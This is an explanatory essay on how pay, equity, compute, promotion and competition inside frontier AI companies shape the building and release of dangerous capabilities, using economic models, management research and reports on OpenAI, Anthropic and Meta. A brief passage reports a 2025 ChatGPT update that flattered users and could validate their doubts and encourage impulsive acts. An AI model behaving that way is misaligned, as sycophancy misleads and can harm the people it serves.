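# How incentives inside AI companies shape the building and release of dangerous capabilities

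## What are the incentives inside an AI company, and what counts as a dangerous capability?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their employees think the technology could do enormous harm. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories need not be hypocrites for earning their living from this technology, and incentives may partly explain why they work on it despite their concerns.

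An incentive is anything, such as pay, status, resources or targets, that makes a choice more or less rewarding for the person or company making it. Having incentives doesn't make someone greedy. An engineer can care a lot about safety and still notice that shipping a feature gets them a good review and that asking for another month of tests leads to an awkward meeting.

### What staff stand to gain, and who decides

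An employee's salary usually depends on their level. Anthropic assigns each new hire a level and refuses to negotiate it, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers haggling unfair (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, the company was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Someone who wants a much higher salary in such a system needs a higher level, so whoever judges promotions has a lot of power.

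Equity means shares in the company, or rights to them, that employees receive as part of their pay and come to own over time through a process called vesting. Management decides how many shares to grant, but their value depends on what investors think the company is worth. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. On those figures, an employee's shares lost a quarter of their paper value in a week, regardless of the employee's own work.

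Managers have more say over bonuses. Meta's scheme for 2026 sorts staff into four ratings, each with a multiplier on a base bonus. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and cited in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026), Meta expected about 20% of staff to earn a 200% multiplier and 70% to earn 115%. Another 7% would get at most 50%, about 3% would get nothing, and a few top performers could reach 300%. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted a simpler programme with more emphasis on outstanding performance. Managers at Meta also now assess how well employees use its AI tools, which affects both bonuses and promotions, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Bonuses can also encourage caution. AI practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable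 Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) described payments to staff for writing up hazards that later came to light.

Status is informal and tends to come from doing work that colleagues find impressive. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that researchers want influence over what gets built and freedom to work their own way, and that status and ideology matter to them as much as money. Promotion can reward the same kind of work. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a first-hand account that an engineer published after leaving the company in 2025, describes leaders rising mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, with little need for political skill.

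Compute, the processing power researchers need to train and test models, is also a reward. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that people on every team there depend on compute for their productivity, and that its allocation causes the company's most intense internal conversations (Kim, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Mark Zuckerberg has described having the most compute per researcher as a way for Meta to attract the best people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

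Executives control this budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) found that OpenAI reassessed allocations every quarter and that researchers could ask for more in between. Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment, a team working on controlling future AI systems, told Kahn that senior staff routinely refused the team's requests for more. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

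Headcount works in much the same way, since a manager with more people can attempt more. When the team building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needed help to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT's engineers and had two experienced people the next day, according to an engineer's account, *Reflections on OpenAI*. Months earlier, company leaders had set the goal of launching a coding agent. Teams turn such goals into numbers. The engineer recalled that everything was measured in "pro subs", subscriptions to a paid tier of ChatGPT. Consumer products also have engagement metrics, such as daily active users or time spent, which track how much people use them.

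### Dangerous capabilities and risky features

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make weapons or acting outside human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks. The dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

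OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves that level for capabilities that open an unprecedented new route to severe harm. A model would reach it in cybersecurity, for instance, if it could use tools to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, with no human help.

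A company can make a model better at hacking without intending to. The Astra tests showed large advances in both coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats cyber skills as also useful for protecting vulnerable systems. A researcher may therefore earn credit for improving a model's programming while also making it better at hacking.

A risky feature is a product behaviour that can harm users or third parties without being a severe capability in itself. For example, after an April 2025 update, ChatGPT flattered users in ways that could validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The boundary between risky features and severe capabilities is not perfectly sharp, since OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among its severe risks, though mainly with election interference and influence campaigns in mind. It calls its approach to measuring manipulation exploratory.

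An inquiry into incentives should include both severe cases and product cases because the evidence is uneven. Severe cases are fewer and newer, while product cases have left more documents and witnesses. The same companies, and often the same managers, handle both, but inferring from one to the other still requires some care. Frontier developers run dedicated tests for weapons and hacking, whereas OpenAI admitted that in 2025 its review of general model behaviour was less formal. A flattering chatbot may therefore have passed a review process that would have stopped a bioweapons risk. On the other hand, the capabilities that worry people most are also some of the most valuable commercially, so the temptation to build and release them may be greater.

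### From research goal to release

OpenAI has published enough about its process for a reader to follow a model from start to finish. Other developers use different names and committees, but they do the work in a similar order.

Incentives first affect the choice of research goals. Executives set broad aims, and individual researchers have a surprising amount of freedom within them. *Reflections on OpenAI* reports that the company had no roadmap for the next quarter when the writer joined, though one existed later. A manager there thought of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Problems that seemed boring or already solved probably got no attention. Status and curiosity matter a good deal in what researchers choose to work on, so a dull but important safety problem starts at a disadvantage.

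The next stage is training, in which a model first learns patterns from a huge body of data. Engineers call the result a base model. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments and put the promising ones into a larger run. Research leaders and executives decide which ideas go in and how much compute the run receives, so the rewards are compute and credit for contributing to a flagship model. Stopping training is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and the "great cost and delays" of making its research systems more secure. The work followed the Astra findings and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

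Engineers then train the base model on feedback. They show it examples of good answers, then have it write its own answers, which are scored. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the scores reflect: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The engineers in charge choose these "reward signals", which reward the model and not the staff, and decide how much each one counts. A team with a target for raising user approval therefore has a reason to give approval more weight in training.

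Companies test a new model in several ways before launch. Staff run it on fixed sets of questions, experts talk to it and form an impression, and safety teams check for serious misuse. For the most capable models, insiders and outsiders also try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing their behaviour. The main decision is which results can block a launch. At OpenAI in early 2025, the blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while the company used measures of deception and invented facts more to track progress.

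Safety and product teams share this work, and testing competes with other work for time and chips. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring of models in training and testing adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Status can also limit what safety teams learn. One systems engineer interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* complained that colleagues might keep details from a safety team because they did not think its members "technical enough".

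Launch review is the internal process that decides whether a model or feature can be released. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on severe risks, and company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to hold back a model if its remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to record its reasons when it judges the risk acceptable. Deciding what is acceptable requires judgement, and the people who decide are also responsible for launch dates and growth.

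At release, executives and product managers choose who gets access and how fast. Much of the reward comes at this stage. Codex attracted users as soon as it appeared in ChatGPT's sidebar. *Reflections on OpenAI*, written by an engineer who worked on Codex, describes the launch as one of the highlights of the engineer's career, after seven weeks of late nights and weekend work.

Later updates repeat much of the cycle on a smaller scale. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the model's first year. Product and research teams have to decide how much scrutiny each change deserves, and calling a change minor saves them time. OpenAI's governance framework allows lighter tests between full assessments and lets the company skip updating its published risk report if a more capable model is due within a month.

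### Individual, company and competitive pressure

Most of the rewards described so far act on individuals, but companies also have their own goals, chiefly revenue and the capital to pay for compute. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. A company with those commitments has to keep growing, even if every employee would accept slower growth.

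Competition between companies is a separate pressure. Anthropic used to promise to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Fortune reported that the company dropped the pledge in 2026, citing competitive pressure. In November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They added that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

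These pressures can change individual engineers' daily work within weeks. In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT first. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents. Teams joined daily calls, and managers encouraged people to change teams temporarily.

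These levels call for different remedies. A treaty between laboratories might ease the pressure from a rival's launch, but it would not change bonuses or promotions inside each company. Companies' talk of competition also deserves some suspicion, because it is convenient for a company to believe that its rivals left it no choice. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that competitive pressure is strong but that a company can resist it, at least for some weeks.

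### Where the evidence comes from

A company's own post-mortem is often the most detailed source on how it made a decision, but the company chooses what to include. OpenAI's account of the 2025 ChatGPT update describes the training signals and tests with some candour but does not cover the targets or bonuses of the people who made the decisions.

Leaked documents fill some of that gap, because employees wrote them for colleagues. But they are usually fragments chosen by whoever leaked them. They can also describe plans rather than outcomes. The Meta figures show how the company expected to distribute ratings, but managers may have distributed them differently.

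Staff testimony is the most direct evidence of motive, but fear and loyalty both distort it. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity, which makes their accounts hard to check, and one disagreed with the others about when the compute shortage began. *Reflections on OpenAI*, written openly and warmly by a former employee, describes itself as "my little window" into a large organisation. Former employees may be accurate about the part of a company they saw, whether they left angry or on good terms.

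Court papers can reveal emails and sworn statements that no company would volunteer. But a complaint presents one side's allegations, and lawyers on both sides choose the passages that help their client.

Academic studies are more systematic, but their authors usually work outside the companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed the safety research that AI companies publish, and added an analysis of corporate incentives partly because some of the research is never published. The unpublished share may be large, since the former OpenAI engineer thought it included most of that company's safety work. Interviews can uncover more of what happens inside a company, but they rely on what a limited number of people remember and are willing to tell an interviewer.

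## Why do engineers build things they believe are risky?

An engineer who helps build a product they believe is risky may be responding to what the company rewards. Management scholars and economists studied this pattern decades before today's AI companies existed, mostly in schools, factories and offices.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The classic account in management research is Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article. It describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One American insurer wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. But customers complained only when they were underpaid. The insurer also tracked how many claims its clerks paid within two days, and checking a doubtful claim took time. New clerks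 soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

Some of Kerr's other examples would be familiar in a software company. Managers hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. They hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news, whether or not it is true.

Kerr thinks organizations reward behavior other than what they say they want partly because managers like simple numbers, and partly because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. He also suggests that the people setting the rewards may be getting what they want. A company that calls safety its priority but promotes people for launches may have designed its rewards badly, or it may prefer launches. Its staff can't easily tell which, and they face the same rewards either way.

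In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another can be sensible, because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. An AI company might reward releases and rely on its engineers' consciences for caution. Kerr accepts that some employees will do good work without a formal reward, but adds that the employer is then only "a fortunate bystander". The arrangement is safe only if conscience keeps engineers cautious as the rewards for release grow.

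### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In standard economic models of pay, a worker did one task, so a stronger reward meant more of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. They use the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers have a reason to shift their time towards what is tested. They also assume that teachers will teach some of the unmeasured skills without extra pay, because people don't dislike all work.

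A small version of their model fits an AI engineer. Suppose the engineer splits effort between capability work, x, which raises a score that the company tracks, and safety work, y, such as looking for failures that no test covers. The company gives a reward of b for each unit of x. It gives nothing for y, but the engineer cares about safety and values each unit of it at m. Effort also costs the engineer time and energy:

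cost = ½(x² + y² + 2gxy)

The number g lies between −1 and 1 and describes how far the two kinds of work compete. When g is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder to fit in. The engineer picks the x and y that make bx + my − cost as large as possible. At that point, a little more of either kind of work would cost exactly as much as it brings in, so b = x + gy and m = y + gx. Solving these two equations gives:

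x = (b − gm)/(1 − g²)

y = (m − gb)/(1 − g²)

The reward for capability work has a minus sign in the formula for y, so a bigger reward reduces safety work whenever g is positive. The table shows what happens as the reward rises while m stays at 1, first when the two kinds of work compete (g = 0.5) and then when they help each other (g = −0.5).

| Reward b | x if g = 0.5 | y if g = 0.5 | x if g = −0.5 | y if g = −0.5 |
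|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When safety work competes with other work, doubling the reward for the other work cuts safety work from 0.67 to 0, even though the engineer cares about safety as much as before. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, so a manager would see the engineer working harder. A colleague who looked only at the safety work might wrongly conclude that the engineer had stopped caring about safety.

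Engineers with greater concern (a higher m) do more safety work at any given reward for capability (b). But each increase of 0.5 in b removes 0.33 units of safety work, however much the engineer cares, until none is left. If the reward doubled, m would have to rise from 1 to 1.5 to keep safety work at 0.67. A company that relies on its engineers' concern to maintain safety work therefore needs them to be more concerned each time it raises the reward for capability.

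Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the best contract may offer no performance reward. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If careful work is essential, a fixed fee is better than a bonus for speed. They find a similar pattern in fast food, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit, while franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the brand, kept at least 90% of sales. An owner has reasons to protect the restaurant's long-term value that a manager on commission would lack. On this reasoning, Meta's plan to pay a few top performers three times the base bonus makes sense only if managers can judge the parts of the job that matter, or if the parts they can't judge matter less.

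The numbers in the table are invented, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Few engineers receive a fixed sum per benchmark point. For most, b is a mix of promotion, bonus, status and compute that depends on a manager's judgement, and a manager who notices and values safety work can reward y as well. Remedies also follow from the model, such as giving the two tasks to different people.

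### When safety work helps the product

People in the industry often say that safety work makes better products. In the model, this means that g is negative, so doing one kind of work makes the other easier. The claim is attractive because a company could then pursue performance as hard as it likes and get more safety as a by-product. In the right-hand columns of the table, where g is −0.5, doubling the reward for capability raises safety work from 2 to 2.67.

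Making a model safer sometimes also makes it a better product. Training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and much more useful. A coding assistant that invents fewer non-existent functions is safer and easier to sell, because paying customers quickly notice and dislike that kind of flaw. Companies have less commercial reason to work on preventing rare harms, or harms to people who aren't customers. A month spent checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon does little for an ordinary subscriber, and the result might delay the launch. When a skill is both valuable and dangerous, as with Astra's hacking ability, limiting the danger also tends to limit what the product can do.

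*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. The studies cover "responsible AI", a broad label that includes work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Practitioners said companies invest in this work more readily when customers ask for it, the company's reputation is at stake, or the law requires it. In some companies, for instance, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

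Customer demand gives safety work commercial value but doesn't change g. Regulation can do more. If a company must complete certain checks before selling a product in a regulated market, those checks become part of shipping it, and the two kinds of work stop competing. But commercial incentives support only the safety work that is good for business. Deng and colleagues cite research in which companies adopted ethical practices selectively, when these suited their commercial interests.

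More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. That would be odd if safety work reliably improved performance, because managers pursuing performance would then want the safety work too, unless they failed to see its benefits. The number of studies shows how widespread the complaint is, but not how much harm the neglect does.

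### Careers and shared responsibility

Many rewards come after the work, as a promotion or an offer from another company, though the model treats them as immediate. Economists call the wish to look good to whoever makes those decisions "career concerns". Such concerns favour work that outsiders can see. Kerr noticed this among professors, whose publications impress other universities while their teaching is hard to document and counts for less elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer can list a launch on a CV but has very little to list after preventing an accident by delaying one.

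*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who coordinate what a team builds and when it ships, and a survey of 303 people in product roles. One interviewee, who wanted a promotion but could not get a product out, said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% said it wasn't clear what responsibility required.

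About 80% of those surveyed had nevertheless taken some precaution, mostly an easy one. Some 47% had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can do without delaying anything, while only 14% had done red teaming or similar tests. Smith and colleagues found that clear incentives were correlated with demanding practices such as audits, but had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy. This fits the idea that people will take small precautions out of conscience but need a reward to take large ones. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and many respondents worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing, not at frontier developers.

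Promotion can also put engineers who care less about safety in charge. Suppose two engineers face the same reward of 1, with g at 0.5, and differ only in m, how much they care about safety. The one with m at 0.5 does 1 unit of capability work and no safety work. The one with m at 1.5 does 0.33 units of capability work and 1.33 of safety work. A manager who ranks them by the measured score will promote the less concerned engineer, who may then set targets for everyone else.

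Fear of damaging their careers matters too. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), whistleblowing harmed people's career prospects in 43–57% of cases. Objecting in a meeting is presumably far less risky, but colleagues who see what happens to whistleblowers may conclude that milder objections could also hurt their careers.

In a large company, an engineer can also assume that somebody else is dealing with the danger. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that products went through so many teams and so much bureaucracy before release that it seemed reasonable to trust that colleagues had already approved them. Earlier research had found that engineers and ethics staff saw product managers as the gatekeepers, while product managers saw themselves as applying standards set by senior leaders. Each group could therefore sincerely believe that the decision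 was someone else's to make.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to say who should answer for the harm it does. Shared responsibility can also lower m, the value an engineer places on safety work in the two-task model, because m depends partly on how much difference the engineer expects that work to make. If a specialist team seems to be handling the problem, m falls, even though the engineer would be just as upset by an accident.

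Shared rewards may make this worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research by Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) on how groups behave more dishonestly when their members share a reward. A successful model release or a rise in the company's share price could be such a reward.

### Who joins and who stays

People also choose where to work. Someone who thinks a company is reckless may never apply, and someone who joins but keeps losing arguments may leave or move to another team. Deng and colleagues found studies in which practitioners said many of their coworkers avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more time, staff and support. Those who stayed in responsible AI often worked beyond their formal roles, and the studies widely cite understaffing as a cause of burnout. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue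 among practitioners who consistently raise fairness concerns in organisations focused on speed and performance metrics.

A few departures can greatly reduce a team's safety work. In a team of ten with five copies of each engineer from the promotion example, average safety work would be 0.67. If two of the more concerned engineers left and the company replaced them with two of the less concerned kind, the average would drop to 0.4, even though no one on the team had changed their mind.

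Selection can also work in the other direction, since some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. Many employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so selection clearly hasn't removed concern from the companies. The overall effect is hard to judge from outside, because resignations by well-known safety researchers get a lot of attention but there is no record of the people who decided not to apply.

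### How a risky practice becomes normal

These mechanisms all let an engineer go on believing that the product is risky, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process in which that belief fades. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, she introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal when nothing bad follows.

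*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of the Challenger disaster and applies it to AI companies. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets. Engineers documented the damage openly, but the shuttle came back each time, and NASA gradually came to treat those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Meanwhile, the launch schedule kept slipping. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

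In Vaughan's account, the managers were experienced and sincerely thought the launch was safe, unlike executives who weigh lives against money and choose the money. Her account also differs from the two-task model, in which the engineer knows that other work is displacing safety work. Under normalisation, the engineer may consider the same reduced level of safety work adequate.

Barkett and colleagues think the same conditions exist in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests, goes on sale and causes no catastrophe, the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. It then counts that record in favour of the next model, even though the next model is more capable. Safety researchers may also know things that never reach the people who decide on a release, simply because the two groups work in different parts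 of the organisation. Barkett and colleagues cite a review that found consistent evidence of such drift in 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

Kroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions, though they reject the framing of AI as an existential threat and worry about harms from systems already in use. They describe companies whose targets reward releases and growth, and whose cultures discourage bad news. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The risk department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. So the argument about drift doesn't depend on accepting the most alarming forecasts about AI.

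Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy with three famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They concede that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that the evidence from AI companies is equally consistent with organisations learning as they go. To distinguish between these explanations, they propose checking whether changes to companies' safety rules follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest normalisation.

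By that test, Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge on training, which it attributed to competitive pressure, looks like normalisation, while OpenAI's training pause after the Astra findings looks more like learning. Establishing a pattern would take many such decisions.

### What happens to engineers who raise concerns

Surveys suggest that software engineers commonly have to work on things they object to, though far from all do. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 practitioners from more than 100 companies, most of them outside the leading AI firms. About 57% saw ethical problems in their employer's software. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey defined ethical problems broadly, including poor access for disabled users as well as the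 sale of personal data, so these figures are weak evidence about severe danger.

Among respondents who had noticed problems, 61% felt that their opinions were valued. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Of those who answered a question about sharing their views with senior colleagues, 27% said that doing so rarely or never influenced the product. Most therefore had at least occasional influence, which is less gloomy than what the interview studies found.

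Olson and colleagues also asked respondents what came first when a team developed new features. Most said quality standards. Of the 22 who said deadlines and answered a follow-up question, 14 said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who said investors' expectations. These groups are tiny, but the result is what the two-task model would predict.

A 2023 study by Widder and colleagues is still the usual reference on engineers who object. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found financial insecurity, workplace culture and company incentives all limited engineers' power to resolve their concerns, and that trying to do so was often exhausting and ineffective. Financial insecurity probably explains less at a company that pays as well as Anthropic, but culture and incentives could matter just as much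 there.

Even when no reward is involved, habit and the way a task is set up can keep engineers from acting on risks they know about. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them write code with an AI assistant. None of the engineers they observed put a security requirement in the first prompt, including those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. No bonus or promotion depended on the exercise. The researchers mainly blame the design of the tools, which present coding as getting something to work and leave security for a later check.

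These causes are also hard to separate in the wider literature. Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were based on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included a controlled experiment. The studies are good evidence that practitioners experience incentives as an obstacle, but much weaker evidence of how much the same people would change their behavior if the rewards changed.

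### Building out of conviction

Many people who build advanced AI would say they aren't acting against their beliefs. Some think severe harm is unlikely, or that existing safeguards are good enough. Others have no strong opinion about where the technology is heading and see their work as an ordinary job. Engineers with these views need no special incentive to continue. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents saw no ethical problems in their employer's software.

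Others take the risk seriously and see it as a reason to stay. They argue that if rivals will build powerful AI anyway, a careful person who refuses to help changes only who builds it. A careful leading company can also test its models more thoroughly, show that precautions are affordable and have more influence on the rules. Anthropic has long used a version of this argument to justify its own existence.

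The argument may well be right, but it depends on conditions that an individual engineer can hardly check. Rivals must be close behind, the company must not be making them go faster, and it must remain careful when care becomes expensive. Employees of several competing companies can each believe that theirs is the most careful, though most of them must be wrong.

A belief can have the same effect as a bonus. Suppose the engineer from the first example, with b and m at 1 and g at 0.5, comes to believe that keeping the company ahead is good for the world, perhaps because it will make the future safer, and so values each unit of capability work at an extra 0.5. The engineer's safety work falls from 0.67 to 0.33, exactly as it would if the company had raised the reward for capability work by 0.5.

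Researchers could in principle separate the effects of conviction and incentives by changing engineers' rewards while keeping the evidence about risk the same. If engineers judged the same model to be safer once their bonus depended on its launch, the reward would be shaping their belief. The practitioner studies mostly cover obstacles in people's work and contain little about how likely those people think a disaster is, so they can't show how many engineers believe they are taking a serious risk. At least some do, since the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can hardly be staying because they think there is nothing to worry about.

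## How do pay and company shares affect judgement about risk?

Shares are probably the largest financial incentive at a frontier developer, and employees who help decide whether a model is safe to release often stand to gain or lose money from that decision.

### What AI companies pay

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that compared this with 18 other large technology companies. OpenAI's average was 34 times what such companies typically paid in shares before they listed on a stock exchange. The Journal expected OpenAI's stock-based pay to reach 46% of its revenue, against about 6% at the other companies. A typical engineer may receive much less than the average, because a few very large packages would raise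 it.

Competition for staff explains much of the increase. In 2025, according to Jacobs, Zuckerberg began making nine-figure offers to senior researchers at rival companies, a few as high as $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, and OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses, some worth millions. Start-ups struggle to match such pay. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes several researchers leaving Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, most for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", although the start-up may also have been short of compute.

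People who assess risk receive shares too. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post focused on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The person in that job has a financial stake in the launches they assess, which is one argument for paying risk evaluators in cash rather than shares.

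New employees in the technology industry usually wait 12 months before they own any of their equity. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait entirely. xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the Journal's explanation that OpenAI wanted to "encourage new employees to take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any shares. OpenAI presumably meant ambitious projects, but the change could also make it easier to object to a launch, since a new engineer fired in the fourth month would now leave with some equity.

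Staff at private companies can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares this way over five years. Nearly half of that came from one sale in October 2025, when more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each (The Decoder, *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*). Anthropic's first sale, in May 2025, was much smaller. Staff who had been there for two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*).

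### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, and they ended the day at $97.17. That price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.75 trillion including promised shares such as staff options, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The listing made thousands of employees millionaires on paper. Amodei said at the Nasdaq that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Gulf News's *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

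Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing gives an unusually detailed picture of staff wealth. Many employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, in Anthropic's case $2.89 on average. At the end of June 2026, the options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to use them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided equally among the 5,300 people who worked there in September, that would be about $18.5 million each. The real distribution is surely much less equal, and former employees hold some of the options.

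About $50 billion of that value had already vested. The other $48 billion had not, so employees had a strong reason to stay. They also had a reason to keep shares they could have sold. In April 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the price it charged the public seven months later.

Amodei's pay for 2025 was about $18 million, roughly three-quarters of it in shares and options. Anthropic pays its executives mostly in equity to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. New awards in 2026 depended on continued service and on the listing going ahead. Such conditions are common at private companies, partly for tax reasons, but they reward executives for taking the company public.

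The executives' existing shares matter far more than their annual pay. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei holds about 245 million shares, including some options. That stake is worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 20% rise in the share price would add $4 billion. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Even a founder who keeps the pledge has a reason to want a high share price, because the donation would be worth more.

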